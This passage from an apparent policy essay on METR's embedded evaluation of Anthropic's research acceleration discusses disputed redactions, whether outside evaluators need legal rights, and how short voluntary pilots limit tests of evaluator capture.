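METR had found problems in the previous risk report too. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report gave inadequate evidence for its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence that appeared after the model's release supported that conclusion. An evaluator asked only whether she agreed with Anthropic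 would have said yes and left the poor evidence unmentioned. Observers at a dominant project should therefore report separately on its conclusions and on its reasons for them.

### Whether the redacted evidence would help others go faster

Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster, but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He added that faster competitors would increase the risks that worried METR. His argument is strongest for information about what caused the acceleration. METR's full analysis estimated how much compute, data and better algorithms had each contributed, and a competitor that saw those figures would know where to focus. A list of the bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome, with an explanation of how, would be even more useful to a competitor.

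The argument for redaction is weaker for the size of the acceleration. Redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates, but a competitor could not learn from a narrower range around 2 how to achieve that acceleration. A narrower range might encourage a competitor to try, as news of o1 may have encouraged DeepSeek. But Anthropic had let METR publish the main estimate by November, so competitors already had most of that encouragement.

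His argument also supports secrecy only towards people who might use the information, which is no reason to withhold the full report from a second evaluator bound by the same rules or a government examiner who could read it on site. Either could have told the public whether METR's interpretation was reasonable. The argument doesn't justify permanent secrecy either. If the evidence is dangerous because it would help competitors catch up, it becomes harmless once they have found the same methods. Anthropic could have agreed to review each redaction after six months, with an outsider deciding whether the reason still applied.

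McCandlish also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. His safety argument may have been sincere, but both motives would lead the company to remove the same passages, so an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees the safety policy containing its thresholds. Someone with fewer responsibilities in the matter should decide what the public may see. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

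In September, before the assessment was finished, Cotra had argued for publishing as much evidence as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safety practices, outside scientists could help set standards, and readers could judge whether evaluators were competent. She accepts that evaluators will have to redact some evidence to protect intellectual property.

Cotra hopes competitors will learn from publication how others monitor and train models for safety, while McCandlish fears they will learn how to do research faster. They could agree about many documents, but not about a technique that did both. His objection is weaker against her point about judging evaluators than against her other points, because a second evaluator could do much of that judging without publication.

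### From voluntary pilots to a compulsory regime

Anthropic and OpenAI opened up to outside evaluators partly because they were competing. Altman made his pledge the same day Anthropic made its own. An evaluator unhappy with one company's terms can point to the other's, and METR now works with both. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could leave and continue its research elsewhere, and customers and regulators would notice. An evaluator who left a dominant project in protest would have nowhere comparable to go, and the project might welcome her departure. Her rights would therefore have to be written into a law or a founding agreement before the project became dominant.

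Voluntary pilots probably also overstate how much access a company will tolerate. Companies volunteer when they don't expect to look very bad, and they can keep the most awkward subjects out of scope. Even Anthropic, which had publicly campaigned for embedded evaluators, removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment. A reluctant host with the same power to redact would probably remove at least as much. Compulsion could help most by taking the final decision on redactions away from the company.

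A law could also give evaluators the right to documents that Anthropic was free to withhold, and let them choose which of OpenAI's training runs to study. But it couldn't make employees speak frankly. Anthropic's staff may talk openly to METR because their employer invited it in and asked them to help. If a regulator imposed evaluators on a project that resented them, staff might answer only in writing, with a lawyer's help. The pilots can't show how much frankness would be lost, because all the hosts were willing. Legal protection for employees who speak to evaluators would reduce the loss, as would choosing evaluators whose technical ability the staff respect.

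The pilots are also too short to test for capture. METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks and Apollo's will last four months, while resident nuclear inspectors stay for years. The pilots could still provide useful evidence if the evaluators answered the same questions throughout and recorded how their answers changed as they got to know the staff. A new evaluator could then review a sample of the same material without seeing the earlier answers.

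On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure. As tests become less informative, evaluators will have to rely more on internal data and on what staff tell them, which are the kinds of evidence developers have so far been least willing to let them publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI have shown some signs of greater openness since METR's report. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress within weeks, including where it stood relative to its safety policy. Later that month, OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. thezvi called the release an excellent sign. It also suggests that a developer can publish a measure of its progress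 without publishing its training methods, although OpenAI still chose which measure to release and when.
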